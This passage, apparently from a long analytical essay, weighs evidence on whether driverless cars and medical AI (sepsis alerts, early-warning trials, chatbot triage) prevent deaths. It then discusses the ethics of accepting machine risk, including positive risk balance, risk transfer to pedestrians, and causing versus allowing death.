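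Waiting can also save lives if it reveals that a car is dangerous before it becomes common. Suppose a company wants its cars to take over 10% of American driving, which would involve about 3,660 deaths a year with human drivers. There is a 90% chance that the cars would cut those deaths by 80% and a 10% chance that they would increase them by 50%, and another year of testing would show which. Waiting would lead to an average of about 2,640 deaths that safer cars would have prevented. It would also prevent an average of about 180 deaths for each year that dangerous cars would otherwise have stayed on the road. Waiting would therefore save lives overall only if the dangerous cars would have stayed on the road for more than 14 years. If the chance that the cars were safer was only 50%, that threshold would fall to about 19 months.

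The year of waiting has to produce evidence, and a fleet that is off the road produces very little. In about half a week, a fleet of Waymo's current size drives the 2 million miles needed to demonstrate an 80% cut in injury crashes. Regulators could let a company run a small fleet and require a good injury record before a large expansion. This would lead to few extra deaths unless it also slowed adoption in the long run. Requiring proof about deaths would lead to more, because with a cap on its growth Waymo would not reach the necessary 580 million miles before early 2028.

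## What evidence is there that medical AI prevents deaths?

Deaths are far more common in hospitals than on the roads, which makes them easier to study. In one large trial, about 3% of ward patients died in hospital. Researchers can therefore count deaths directly in a hospital trial, though few have done so in trials of medical AI. People who argue for these tools often start instead from the number of patients who die of medical mistakes, much as advocates of driverless cars start from the number of road deaths.

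### Deaths from medical error and misdiagnosis

In 2000 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated that medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The estimate led to congressional hearings, according to *Global Trends and Forecast of the Burden of Adverse Effects*. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University put the number at about 250,000, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death. Researchers elsewhere also repeat that ranking, as in *Characteristics and trends of medical malpractice claims in Japan*. *Errors in Diagnosing Infectious Diseases* cites 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths a year from diagnostic errors alone.

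Makary and Daniel estimated these deaths by averaging the death rates from a handful of earlier studies and multiplying by about 35 million hospital admissions. The result depends heavily on which studies go into the average. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, report that earlier estimates of preventable deaths ranged from 0.1% to 0.7% of admissions. For 35 million admissions, that is 35,000 to 245,000 deaths, so Makary and Daniel's figure is slightly above the top of the range.

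In most of these studies, doctors read a dead patient's records and judge whether better care would have saved the patient. Kobewka and colleagues note doubts about whether such reviews can measure "preventability". *Hospital deaths and adverse events in Brazil* reports that Sox and colleagues criticised the Institute of Medicine's estimate for relying on them.

Estimates of misdiagnosis can be even rougher. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* applies an error rate of 5–20% to 1.3 billion American health care visits a year and gets 65 to 260 million diagnostic errors. The rate comes from autopsies and expert opinion, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for routine visits, such as one about a rash. Most errors also do limited harm. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*,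 reviewers found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients, and major harm in 5 of those 52.

Even an accurate toll would not equal the number of deaths that AI could prevent. It includes deaths from surgical errors and hospital-acquired infections, which a program that reads heart tracings can't prevent, and some patients who would have died soon anyway. It also leaves out the mistakes AI would make, just as the 94% figure for human error left out the mistakes of driverless cars.

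### From a correct alert to a life saved

Most medical AI warns a doctor or nurse rather than treating patients itself, so it saves a patient only if the warning is right and early enough, somebody sees it, that person changes the patient's care, and the change prevents the death. The chance of saving a patient is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the patients who would otherwise die, staff look at 75% of those alerts in time, they change the treatment in half of these cases, and the new treatment saves one patient in five. The tool then prevents 6% of deaths (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2), minus any deaths caused by treating false alarms.

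False alarms are common even in recent models. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) tested a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. The model gave some advance warning, but they thought its high false-positive rate might limit its usefulness.

Staff also take no action on many alerts. In the Korean study *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, staff acted on just under half of the alerts.

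A doctor may also see an alert without changing the patient's care. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomised trial of software that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weak heart. The obvious next step is an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1% of patients whose doctors received the software's results had one, compared with 17.3% of patients whose doctors did not. Death rates were also almost the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

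*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a trial in which a language model gave doctors quick feedback on whether they had followed Medicare's checklist for severe sepsis. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but there was no significant effect on deaths within 30 days, according to Clinical Trials Arena. A trial with 301 patients could easily miss even a large effect on deaths, so this result doesn't show that the checklist is useless.

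### Sepsis alerts

Much of the early enthusiasm came from two sepsis systems. Staff at five Johns Hopkins hospitals used the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) in more than 760,000 patient encounters, according to Scientific American. Its lead developer, Suchi Saria, founded the company Bayesian Health to develop it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The other system, COMPOSER, alerts nurses in emergency departments. The hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after it was introduced, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*.

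Neither comparison was randomized. Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, but staff responded to some alerts faster than others. A nurse on a quiet shift may answer alerts quickly and also give better care in other ways. Doctors may hesitate over confusing cases, which could be more dangerous to begin with. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but only those that hospitals record. The Korean cardiac arrest study has the same weakness, since its lower death rate (1.70% against 2.74%) comes from comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts that they didn't.

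COMPOSER's result comes from comparing patients before and after its introduction, so it may include the effects of other improvements over the same period. For example, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced its tool. When the researchers also accounted for the change in a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the tool had no effect.

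In July 2026 RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, reported on 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals where software now calls a rapid response team automatically. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for risk, so recorded differences between the patients explain about a quarter of the improvement. Unrecorded differences could explain more of it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the result only as an association.

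Many American hospitals used a sepsis model built into record software from Epic, the country's largest supplier of such software. In an independent test, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Epic has since replaced it, and told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that researchers had independently validated its current model at four health systems in 2026. Accurate alerts would still be only the first step towards preventing deaths, and *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts looked at what happened to patients.

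The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert, the SCREEN trial of 2025, used no machine learning. The software alerted staff when a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure or a change in mental state) within 12 hours. Wards in five Saudi hospitals began with the alerts hidden and made them visible at randomly chosen times. The trial included 60,055 patients, and the share who died in hospital was 3.2% when alerts were visible and 3.1% when they were hidden. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

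The adjustment makes sense because wards switched over as the Covid-19 pandemic grew, and 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the whole benefit depends on the statistical model correcting for this by the right amount, and Critical Care Reviews judges the result sensitive to the model's assumptions. The alerts may also have done harm, since patients with visible alerts were more likely to start dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%) and to have *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can bring on.

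Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died the next day counted as a survivor. This is a serious limitation. The article also says that, on the unadjusted figures, hospitals would have to screen 1,000 patients to prevent one death. That estimate is too generous to the alerts, because the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with them.

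### Randomised trials that found fewer deaths

The best evidence that medical AI prevents deaths comes from two randomised trials of alerts for hospital patients.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of software that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. The software warned the doctor when a patient's risk score was in the top 5%. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

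This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the researchers assigned each patient individually. Differences between wards or years therefore can't explain the result. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as it should be if the alerts worked. Their risk of death fell by 31%, and they received more intensive care. The paper found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main result.

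The confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. One secondary result is also hard to take at face value. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a drop of more than 90% that must be based on very few deaths. Lin and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully know how the alerts reduced deaths, and several of them may profit from sales of the software. A second hospital group with no stake in the software should repeat the trial.

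The other trial, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), tested software that learns from nurses' behaviour. When nurses worry about a patient, they check more often and write more notes, sometimes before blood pressure or laboratory results change. CONCERN turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see.

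The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States and covered 60,893 hospital stays. It compared 37 hospital units that showed the icon with 37 that did not. There were 181 deaths in the group with the icon (0.55%) and 265 in the group without it (0.95%). After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the group with the icon. NEJM Journal Watch gives this as one death prevented for every 250 patients.

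That is a remarkable result for a coloured icon, but the way the researchers counted deaths is a reason for caution. They did not count a death if the patient had already developed sepsis, gone into cardiac arrest or been moved unexpectedly to intensive care. Unexpected moves to intensive care were 25% more common with the icon, so some deaths may have gone uncounted.

A rough check suggests that these moves can't explain the whole difference. At the other group's rates, the group with the icon would have had 314 deaths and 447 moves to intensive care. It actually had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more moves, so even if all 58 extra patients had died, there would still have been 75 fewer deaths. However, about 1,500 patients in each group had sepsis first, and the comparison leaves out any who died of it.

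The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such an order with a dying patient, the results could omit that patient's death even though no one had lived longer. Counting every death, regardless of what happened before it, would solve both problems.

If CONCERN saved one life per 250 patients across 35 million admissions a year, it would save 140,000 lives annually, far more than the Institute of Medicine's highest estimate of all the deaths that errors cause in American hospitals. That estimate may be too low, but it is more likely that CONCERN would save fewer lives elsewhere than it appeared to save in these four hospitals.

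In another trial, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, put displays of patients' changing risk at some beds and not others, and found no improvement in outcomes. But staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, often because the patients were sicker, and the researchers had to remove these patients from the analysis. The result is therefore weak evidence against such displays.

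*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that a Cochrane review found no consistent benefit for patients from earlier, simpler warning scores combined with rapid response teams. AI predicts deterioration better than those scores do, but the same busy staff still have to respond to its warnings.

### Detecting more cancers, and the arrhythmia trial

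There are good randomised results for AI in cancer screening, but none yet on deaths. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

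The gain in detection is real, but detection is a surrogate endpoint, like the injuries that stand in for deaths in studies of driverless cars. Finding a cancer earlier saves a woman's life only if earlier treatment works better for her. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those leads only to more surgery and worry. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide, because screening failed to catch them in time, but chance could explain the difference in that number. Nobody can yet convert the extra detections into a number of lives saved.

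Doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial how badly a surrogate can mislead. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the extra beats, assuming this would prevent deaths. The trial accepted only patients in whom the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

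Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, even though they suppressed extra heartbeats as doctors intended. The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them didn't repair the damage, and the drugs could set off a fatal rhythm.

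Alerts can lead to drugs and procedures that harm people, as the dialysis and infection figures from the Saudi trial suggest. It also isn't always clear whether a rise in a surrogate measure is good or bad. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) counted moves to intensive care as a bad outcome, along with cardiac arrests and calls to the rapid response team, and found that the rate of these events was 10.4 percentage points lower with an AI tool. Rossetti and colleagues found more moves to intensive care with CONCERN, and think that moving patients early may be how it saved them. Without a count of deaths, a hospital that saw such moves rise would not know whether to keep its software.

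### Emergency departments and chatbots

Evidence from emergency departments mostly concerns speed. In a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when the department had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Quick antibiotics matter in sepsis, but time to treatment is another surrogate for survival.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about one in eight American adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Chatbots could save many lives by sending people to hospital in time, or cause many deaths by wrongly reassuring them.

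OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and the first independent safety test appeared the next month, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 written medical cases, varying the circumstances of each in 16 ways, for a total of 960 responses. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was. The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. It rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

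The 52% may be due as much to the test as to the chatbot. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the chatbot had to answer with a single letter from A to D and could not ask questions or use outside information. People at home don't impose these limits, but they also describe their symptoms less clearly than doctors who write test cases, so it is hard to tell whether ordinary use would be safer.

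Results also vary with the subject and the chatbot. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also used four fixed levels of urgency, but found only 23 cases in which a chatbot underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of those answers and in 95.6% of answers overall, so a user could not have spotted the dangerous ones by asking how sure the chatbot was.

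None of these tests measured deaths, or even what a patient did next. They also didn't compare the chatbots' advice with what people would have done on their own. Someone a chatbot tells to wait might otherwise have gone to hospital, or might have stayed at home and told nobody. To find out whether chatbots save lives, researchers would have to follow and compare people who have access to one and similar people who don't.

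### How large a trial would have to be

Hospital deaths are fairly common, so testing whether medical AI reduces them is much more practical than detecting small improvements in road safety, which takes billions of miles of driving. The table gives the approximate number of people needed for a trial that randomly assigns individuals to two equal groups, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. The breast cancer death rate is only an illustrative assumption.

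| Setting | Deaths without AI | Reduction to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital wards | 3.1% | 20% | 22,000 |
| Hospital wards | 3.1% | 10% | 93,000 |
| Hospital wards | 3.1% | 5% | 380,000 |
| Breast screening, over ten years | 0.4% | 10% | 740,000 |

On these assumptions, the Swedish mammography trial would need about seven times as many women, followed for a decade, to detect a 10% cut in deaths. By then, the software would be long out of date. Screening programmes will probably have to rely on surrogate outcomes, and the best available is cancers that appear between screenings.

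That reason doesn't apply to hospital alerts. Trials that assign whole wards need more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and circumstances. The SCREEN researchers planned for 65,250 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%, when about 19,000 would have been enough if patients had been assigned individually. Individual assignment isn't always possible, since a nurse who learns from one patient's alert may treat the next patient differently, but Lin and colleagues did it with a warning sent to the doctor. A trial would also have to follow patients after they go home and count every death, including deaths in intensive care and after a do-not-resuscitate order.

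Hospitals often introduce these systems to enough patients for such a trial but don't run one. Johns Hopkins used TREWS in more than 760,000 encounters over two years. Many were probably short visits with a low risk of death, but if the hospitals had shown the alerts for a random half of patients and hidden them for the rest, they could probably have detected even a modest reduction in deaths. TREWS reached the market with its effect on deaths still in doubt. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it by May 2026, when the trade magazine HospiMedica reported the news under the headline *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026). A random rollout would have delayed the alerts for half the patients, but a hospital that can train only some of its staff at a time has to make some patients wait anyway.

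## Does a net saving of lives justify the risk?

Even if a machine would reduce the number of deaths as predicted, the argument from lives saved still depends on the moral premise that a death delay allows counts the same as one the machine causes. It also assumes that only the total matters, not who dies or how.

### Positive risk balance

A machine meets the standard of positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the humans it replaces. The standard comes from the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a panel that Germany's transport minister set up in 2016. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and carmakers' executives. The panel wrote that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. It added that if the balance is positive, risks that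 technology can't remove don't rule out introducing the cars.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A car that meets it could still be unacceptable for other reasons. The Ethics Commission gave several, such as choosing victims by age or sex in an unavoidable crash.

The ministry's own list of key findings, which the Australian research centre iMOVE published, is less careful than the full report. It calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers, while the report says only that introducing the cars "may be" ethically mandated. The report later contributed to Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023). In the United States, Waymo and Cruise made positive risk balance their main public measure of safety, as Koopman and the law professor William Widen point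 out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

Whether driverless cars produce a net saving depends on which harms count and what the cars are compared with. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that people usually look for a lower death rate, and suggest including injuries and perhaps property damage. Suppose a driverless car has a death rate 10% lower than the average car's, but only because it has automatic emergency brakes that many older cars lack. A human driver in the same car might have an even lower death rate.

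In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where the harm prevented by a car's brakes offsets the harm added by its automation. They cite an estimate that early users of one partly automated system crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. Waymo's safety advantage doesn't seem to come from a risk subsidy, since it barely shrinks when Swiss Re compares Waymo with modern human-driven cars.

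### The case for counting every life equally

The argument for relying on the total number of deaths is that someone who dies because of a software fault loses no more than someone who dies because of a drunk driver. If a regulator refuses a machine that would cut deaths from 100 to 60, 40 more people die, and their lives matter as much as anyone else's.

This argument can persuade people who aren't utilitarians. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) reject the view that morality is only about maximising good outcomes, but they still think that even a small reduction in deaths would be a powerful reason to promote autonomous cars. A 5% reduction in the 2025 American road death toll would save about 1,800 lives a year.

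Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, has argued for years that driverless cars need ethical rules. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), he acknowledged that perhaps the strongest objection to his field is that slowing automation harms the people who die in the meantime. One of his replies was that the safety benefits were still speculative. That reply was fair in 2014 but is much weaker now, at least for injuries.

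In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that human driving could become wrong once driverless cars are less dangerous to third parties. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because people need to get around, but condemns drunk driving because it adds unnecessary danger. Sparrow and Howard argue that anyone who drives once driverless cars are safer for others becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because that person also adds unnecessary danger.

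By the same reasoning, Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical for companies to sell the cars until they are safer than human drivers. They would therefore reject releasing cars that are 10% more dangerous than human drivers in the hope that the cars improve, even though doing so saves lives overall in the simplified version of RAND's model. Koopman and Widen object to such a policy because it makes today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones.

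Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, thought that Sparrow and Howard had asserted their conclusion more than argued for it. They supplied the missing premise, which is that if two ways of doing something are equally available and about equally effective and costly, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. They would count even a 5% or 10% higher risk as significant when it falls on a large population. A human driver imposes five times the risk of a car that is 80% safer.

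By this test, nobody has a duty to give up driving yet. Driverless cars are not as available as ordinary ones, and Bhargava and Berkey have in mind cars that can drive anywhere, which Waymo's can't. But their argument has one advantage over the general argument from lives saved. It doesn't depend on treating failing to prevent a death like causing one, because the human driver imposes the risk.

A self-driving car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes. Suppose that a tenth of drivers account for half of all deaths. A car that is 20% safer than the average driver would then be 44% more dangerous than the average for the other nine-tenths. Replacing all human drivers with such cars would still save lives, but many careful people would be safer driving themselves.

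A utilitarian would release this car, while a follower of Kant, who held that nobody should be treated merely as a means to other people's ends, might wait until it was safer than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard side with the utilitarians on public policy, because waiting would "risk the lives of many to avoid risking the lives of a few". They also expect the gap to close quickly. If the car were 80% safer than the average, it would be 64% safer than the careful majority in this example, and both sides would agree to release it.

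### When the total falls but pedestrians' deaths rise

Suppose that 100 people a year die on a country's roads, and that driverless cars would change the numbers as follows:

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The cars save 40 lives on balance, but they also transfer risk from people in cars to pedestrians. Fifty fewer people die in cars while 10 more die on foot, which raises the risk of walking by half. This outcome would go against a European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles (2020), which recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if the total falls. Koopman gives a more extreme example, in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the victims are children hit at school crossings by speeding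 cars that have run a red light. He doubts that the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

The philosopher Patrick Lin worries more broadly about trading some people's lives for others'. If driverless cars halved a toll of 32,000 deaths, he wrote, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that the decision should be judged by each person's risk when it is made, not by who turns out to be unlucky. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but wearing it was still in that person's interest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that their reply fails if the cars raise the risk for an identifiable group.

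Most pedestrians also travel by car, so pedestrians as a whole are not such a group. In the example, someone who walks and rides an average amount has a 40% lower risk of dying overall. Someone who walks an average amount gains as long as they ride at least a fifth as much as the average person. People who walk a lot and hardly ever ride in a car are worse off, and they may include many children and people who can't afford the fare. The reply to Lin therefore works for most of the population, but not for them.

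A rule against any increase in risk for any group would be too strict. Koopman and Widen list road workers, cyclists, children, the elderly, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing among the groups that might need protection. With enough groups, the risk will almost certainly rise for at least one. Koopman's more recent wording, that there should be no "substantive increase" in risk for an identifiable group of road users, is easier to apply.

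Regulators also have more options than accepting or rejecting the cars. Suppose the company could make them slow down near pedestrians, which would keep pedestrian deaths at 20 but lead to more rear-end collisions, so that 45 people died in cars. The total would be 65 instead of 60, but the cars would still save 35 lives without making walking more dangerous. Many people would prefer this design, but a regulator who looked only at the total would have to reject it.

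To date, Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have, so risk transfer is not currently a good objection to them. The possibility of risk transfer is still a good reason to keep publishing separate figures for each kind of road user.

### Errors that no careful driver would make

Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car with an excellent average safety record that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing. The law would normally treat a human driver who did this as negligent, even after many years without a crash. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want companies to reduce total harm and also make negligent driving by computers vanishingly rare.

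Some real errors have been of this kind. One robotaxi ran into the back half of an articulated bus because its software was tracking only the front half. Tesla had to recall cars because its engineers had deliberately programmed the driver-assistance software to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

Someone who cares only about the total can reply that it already includes these deaths. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for crashes caused by driverless cars may delay systems that would greatly reduce risk. Machines will fail in different ways from people, but it would be strange to prefer 100 deaths from familiar mistakes, such as drunk driving, to 60 from unfamiliar ones.

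A net saving of lives is a good argument against permanently banning self-driving cars, but it does little to justify leaving a fault in them. If engineers can correct the fault without making anything else worse, the fair comparison is between the car with the fault and the same car without it, however many lives the car saves compared with human drivers.

The decision is harder when a fault takes time to fix. If Waymo's fleet saves about 1.8 lives a year, as estimated earlier, suspending it for a month would lead to about 0.15 extra deaths. The suspension would therefore save lives overall if the fault had more than about a 15% chance of killing someone that month. If equally safe cars did a tenth of American driving, a month's suspension would lead to about 240 extra deaths, so only a very dangerous fault would justify taking the cars off the road while it was fixed.

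### Who bears the risk, who profits and who decides

Robotaxi passengers choose to accept the risk of riding in one, but pedestrians nearby are exposed without choosing to be. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) shows how a company could also shift risk without meaning to be unfair. The example is a Google patent for a car that, when it is in the middle lane between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car to minimise total harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group having been asked. If people on low incomes tend to own the smaller cars, they would bear more of the risk.

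Human drivers also choose where to position themselves in a lane, but they do so individually and mostly by instinct. Kauppinen observes in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that software makes it possible to apply principles for distributing risk in advance. Someone therefore has to choose those principles. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that companies will follow ethical restrictions that reduce their profits, since they normally make decisions to satisfy customers. A robotaxi company's customers are its passengers, and people outside the car have no comparable influence.

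Some places can also bear more of the risk than others. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but the Tenderloin also has some of the most emergency calls of any area in the country, so robotaxis there have more chances to get in firefighters' way. The figures therefore don't show that the companies imposed an unfair share of the risk on the district.

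If everyone had to consent to the risk, no car could drive on a public road, because human drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. A regulator who refuses to allow safer cars also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Consent therefore can't settle whether to allow the cars, but it is a reason to let the people at risk influence the decision through elected governments. The Ethics Commission similarly held that societies should weigh safety against freedom through a democratic process.

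The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied how radiation protection deals with unequal risks, and Goodall suggests driverless cars could use a similar combination of principles. Anyone who exposes people to radiation has to show that the exposure does more good than harm, keep the total dose as low as is reasonable, and keep each person's dose below a fixed limit. Positive risk balance resembles only the first of these requirements. In the pedestrian example, a limit set at the present risk of walking would rule out the design with 60 deaths but allow the one with 65. This approach seems better than counting only the total or giving every group a veto.

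### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five dying ones, even though four more people would live. If the same applies to driverless cars, a company that releases them is responsible for the people they kill, while a regulator who blocks them has only left an existing danger in place.

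The strength of this objection depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one, and on how much safer the machine is. A machine that is 80% safer would replace 100 deaths with 20. Even if all 20 victims would otherwise have lived, releasing it would be justified unless causing a death was more than five times as bad as allowing one. A machine that is 10% safer would replace 100 deaths with 90, and on the same assumption, releasing it would be unjustified if causing a death was even 12% worse. The objection is therefore a serious problem for RAND's 10% policy, but a much smaller one for cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be.

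The regulator is also probably more than a bystander, since governments build the roads, license human drivers and set the speed limits. Sparrow and Howard point out that many laws allow risks that a lower speed limit would reduce. When a state permits human driving but prohibits a safer machine, it has chosen between two dangerous activities and is partly responsible for the deaths from either.

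Still, a company that puts a faulty car on the road has contributed to a particular death in a way that a regulator who delayed a permit has not. This difference therefore matters more for deciding who should be held responsible for a crash than for deciding whether to allow the cars.

In 2006, Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, in a case about shooting down hijacked aircraft. Germany's Ethics Commission applied the same reasoning to emergencies and said a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. But it thought that programming cars in advance to minimise the number of victims could be acceptable if this reduced the risk to every road user equally, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

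### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is a particular person known to be in danger, such as a miner trapped underground. A statistical victim is one of the people who will die if a risk continues, though nobody can say which. Societies often spend far more on rescuing identified victims than on preventing the same number of deaths through safer roads. Goodall notes that the US Transportation Department valued preventing one statistical death at $9.4 million, but that few people would use this figure to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and that nobody may pay that amount for the right to kill someone.

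Some philosophers defend treating a small risk shared by many people differently from the near-certain death of one person, because they think a policy should be justifiable to each person it affects. If a new vaccine carries a tiny risk of death but protects everyone from a greater one, each person has a good reason to accept it, whereas a person picked out in advance to die for others' benefit does not. On this view, someone who faces almost certain death also has a stronger claim to help than any one of a million people who each face a one-in-a-million risk.

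The main argument against this is that statistical victims are real people. If 300 million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk, about 300 of them will die, and their deaths will be as bad as the miner's. Suppose a sealed envelope contained the names of everyone who would die under a policy. It is hard to see why opening the envelope and learning the names should by itself make the policy wrong.

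Goodall suggests increasing the value placed on a life steeply as the person's death becomes more certain. This would match how people treat trapped miners, but a government that applied it everywhere would sometimes save one person in obvious danger instead of preventing several deaths from small risks spread across many people.

When a regulator decides whether to license driverless cars, the people the cars will kill and the people they will save are all statistical, in that nobody can yet identify them. After a fatal crash, the public can learn the victim's name, as it did when Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, but the people the cars save can almost never learn that they would have died if a human had been driving. The distinction between identified and statistical lives is therefore no reason for the regulator to give the cars' future victims extra weight, though it helps explain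 why a single crash can have so much influence.

### Permitted, required or exempt from liability

People who cite lives saved may be arguing that governments should permit an AI system, that someone has a duty to use it, or that its maker shouldn't have to compensate the people it harms. A net saving of lives supports some of these conclusions much more strongly than others.

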